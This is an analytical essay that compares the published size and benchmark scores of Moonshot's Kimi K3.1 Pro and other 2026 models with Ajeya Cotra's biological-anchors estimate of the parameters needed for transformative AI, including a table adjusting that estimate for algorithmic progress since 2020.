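Kimi's size is public, so comparing its abilities with Cotra's estimate doesn't require guessing a parameter count. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua.

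K3.1 Pro followed on 24 October. *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (邹, 2026) reports that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an AI agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, K3.1 Pro scored 92.7 percent with tools, a few points behind both models.

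These results put an upper limit on the model size needed for the work these tests cover. Even if GPT-6 Astra has 10 or 20 trillion parameters, scoring 58 percent on Terminal-Bench doesn't require that many, since a model with 2.8 trillion does better. Some of the most impressive results of 2026 don't set such a limit. For example, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra settled two mathematical conjectures. That might have required a larger model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how large GPT-6 Astra is.

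Models have also improved quickly without getting larger. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. It put much more computation into later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, without repeating the initial training on general data. 虎嗅网 reports that this raised the model's score on Artificial Analysis' index from about 44 to about 55. On a Moonshot test designed to provoke false statements, the share of factual claims that were wrong fell from 23.4 to 8.3 percent. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training improved Mistral Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence.

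So a network about a hundredth of Cotra's median size can do demanding professional work. One reader of Cotra's draft thought that some human tasks must need at least 1e13 parameters. If such tasks exist, they don't include most of what Terminal-Bench tests.

Cotra's estimate, however, is for a model that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, which Kimi K3.1 Pro does not do. By her estimate, a model of its size would probably not be enough. Six years of growth have moved leading models only through the lower part of her distribution for parameters. If that distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, there is about a 5 percent chance that a model the size of GPT-3 or smaller would be enough, and about a 15 percent chance for one the size of K3.1 Pro. The chance rises to 23 percent for a model the size of GPT-5.5, if GPT-5.5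 really has 9.7 trillion parameters.

Current abilities are still a reason to lower the median. Someone who expected a transformative model to need about 3e14 parameters should have been less confident that 2.8e12 would be enough to compete on long programming tasks than someone who expected it to need about 1e13. How much to lower the median depends on how far today's models are from being transformative, which the tests don't measure. Kimi K3 met only about half of the grading criteria in Artificial Analysis' office assignments, and the remaining work may need a much larger network or just better training.

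### How much the 2020 methods explain

A defender of the estimate can reply that 3e14 parameters was the size for a model built with 2020 methods, so K3.1 Pro should be compared with the equivalent number of parameters under today's methods.

The answer depends on how fast methods improved and on how much of the improvement went into making models smaller. The table compares the rate Cotra expected, about 1.3-fold a year, with Astral Codex Ten's figure of threefold a year. The third row assumes that smaller models account for a factor of 27 in the total saving of about 730-fold, which is half of it on a logarithmic scale.

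| Improvement from 2020 to 2026 | Size now equivalent to 3e14 in 2020 | Compared with K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None that reduces size | 3e14 | 107 times larger |
| Cotra's expected rate, all from size | 1.3e14 | 46 times larger |
| Threefold a year, half from size | 4.8e13 | 17 times larger |
| Threefold a year, all from size | 8e12 | 3 times larger |

On a logarithmic scale, the reply accounts for about a fifth of the gap at the rate Cotra expected, and about four fifths in the most favourable case. That case is too generous, because sparse designs, one of the main improvements since 2020, save computation but increase total parameters. Better training data and reinforcement learning also improve a model without changing its size. For storing facts, there may be no conversion at all, since Li found that open models of a given size recall no more in 2026 than in 2023. The third row is closer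 to what the evidence supports, though its figure of one half is only a guess.

The defence also works well only with a rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra didn't predict. She entered the rate as a fixed value, without a probability distribution. Astral Codex Ten quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that this made the forecast overconfident. Even if the brain-based figure for 2020 was right, it could have been a poor guide to the models of 2026, because anyone who combined it with her expected rate would now be looking for a model with 1.3e14 parameters.

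Kimi K2 falls much further short of the brain-based estimate in training computation than in size. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3e24 FLOP at six FLOP per active parameter per token. Five years of threefold annual improvement reduce Cotra's short-horizon median from 1e31 FLOP to about 4e28, which is still 14,000 times what K2 used. After the same conversion, K2 is only 14 times too small in total parameters. The two gaps differ so much because K2 performs very little arithmetic per stored parameter and gets feedback on every token.

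Cotra's estimate of training computation implies that models like K2 should be far from transformative, even after allowing for better methods. However, the largest models are already close to the size she estimated, under the most favourable conversion. If a model of K3.1 Pro's size became transformative in 2027 through further training alone, her median size estimate would be about 1.5 times too high under that conversion, or about 39 times too high with the rate of progress she expected.
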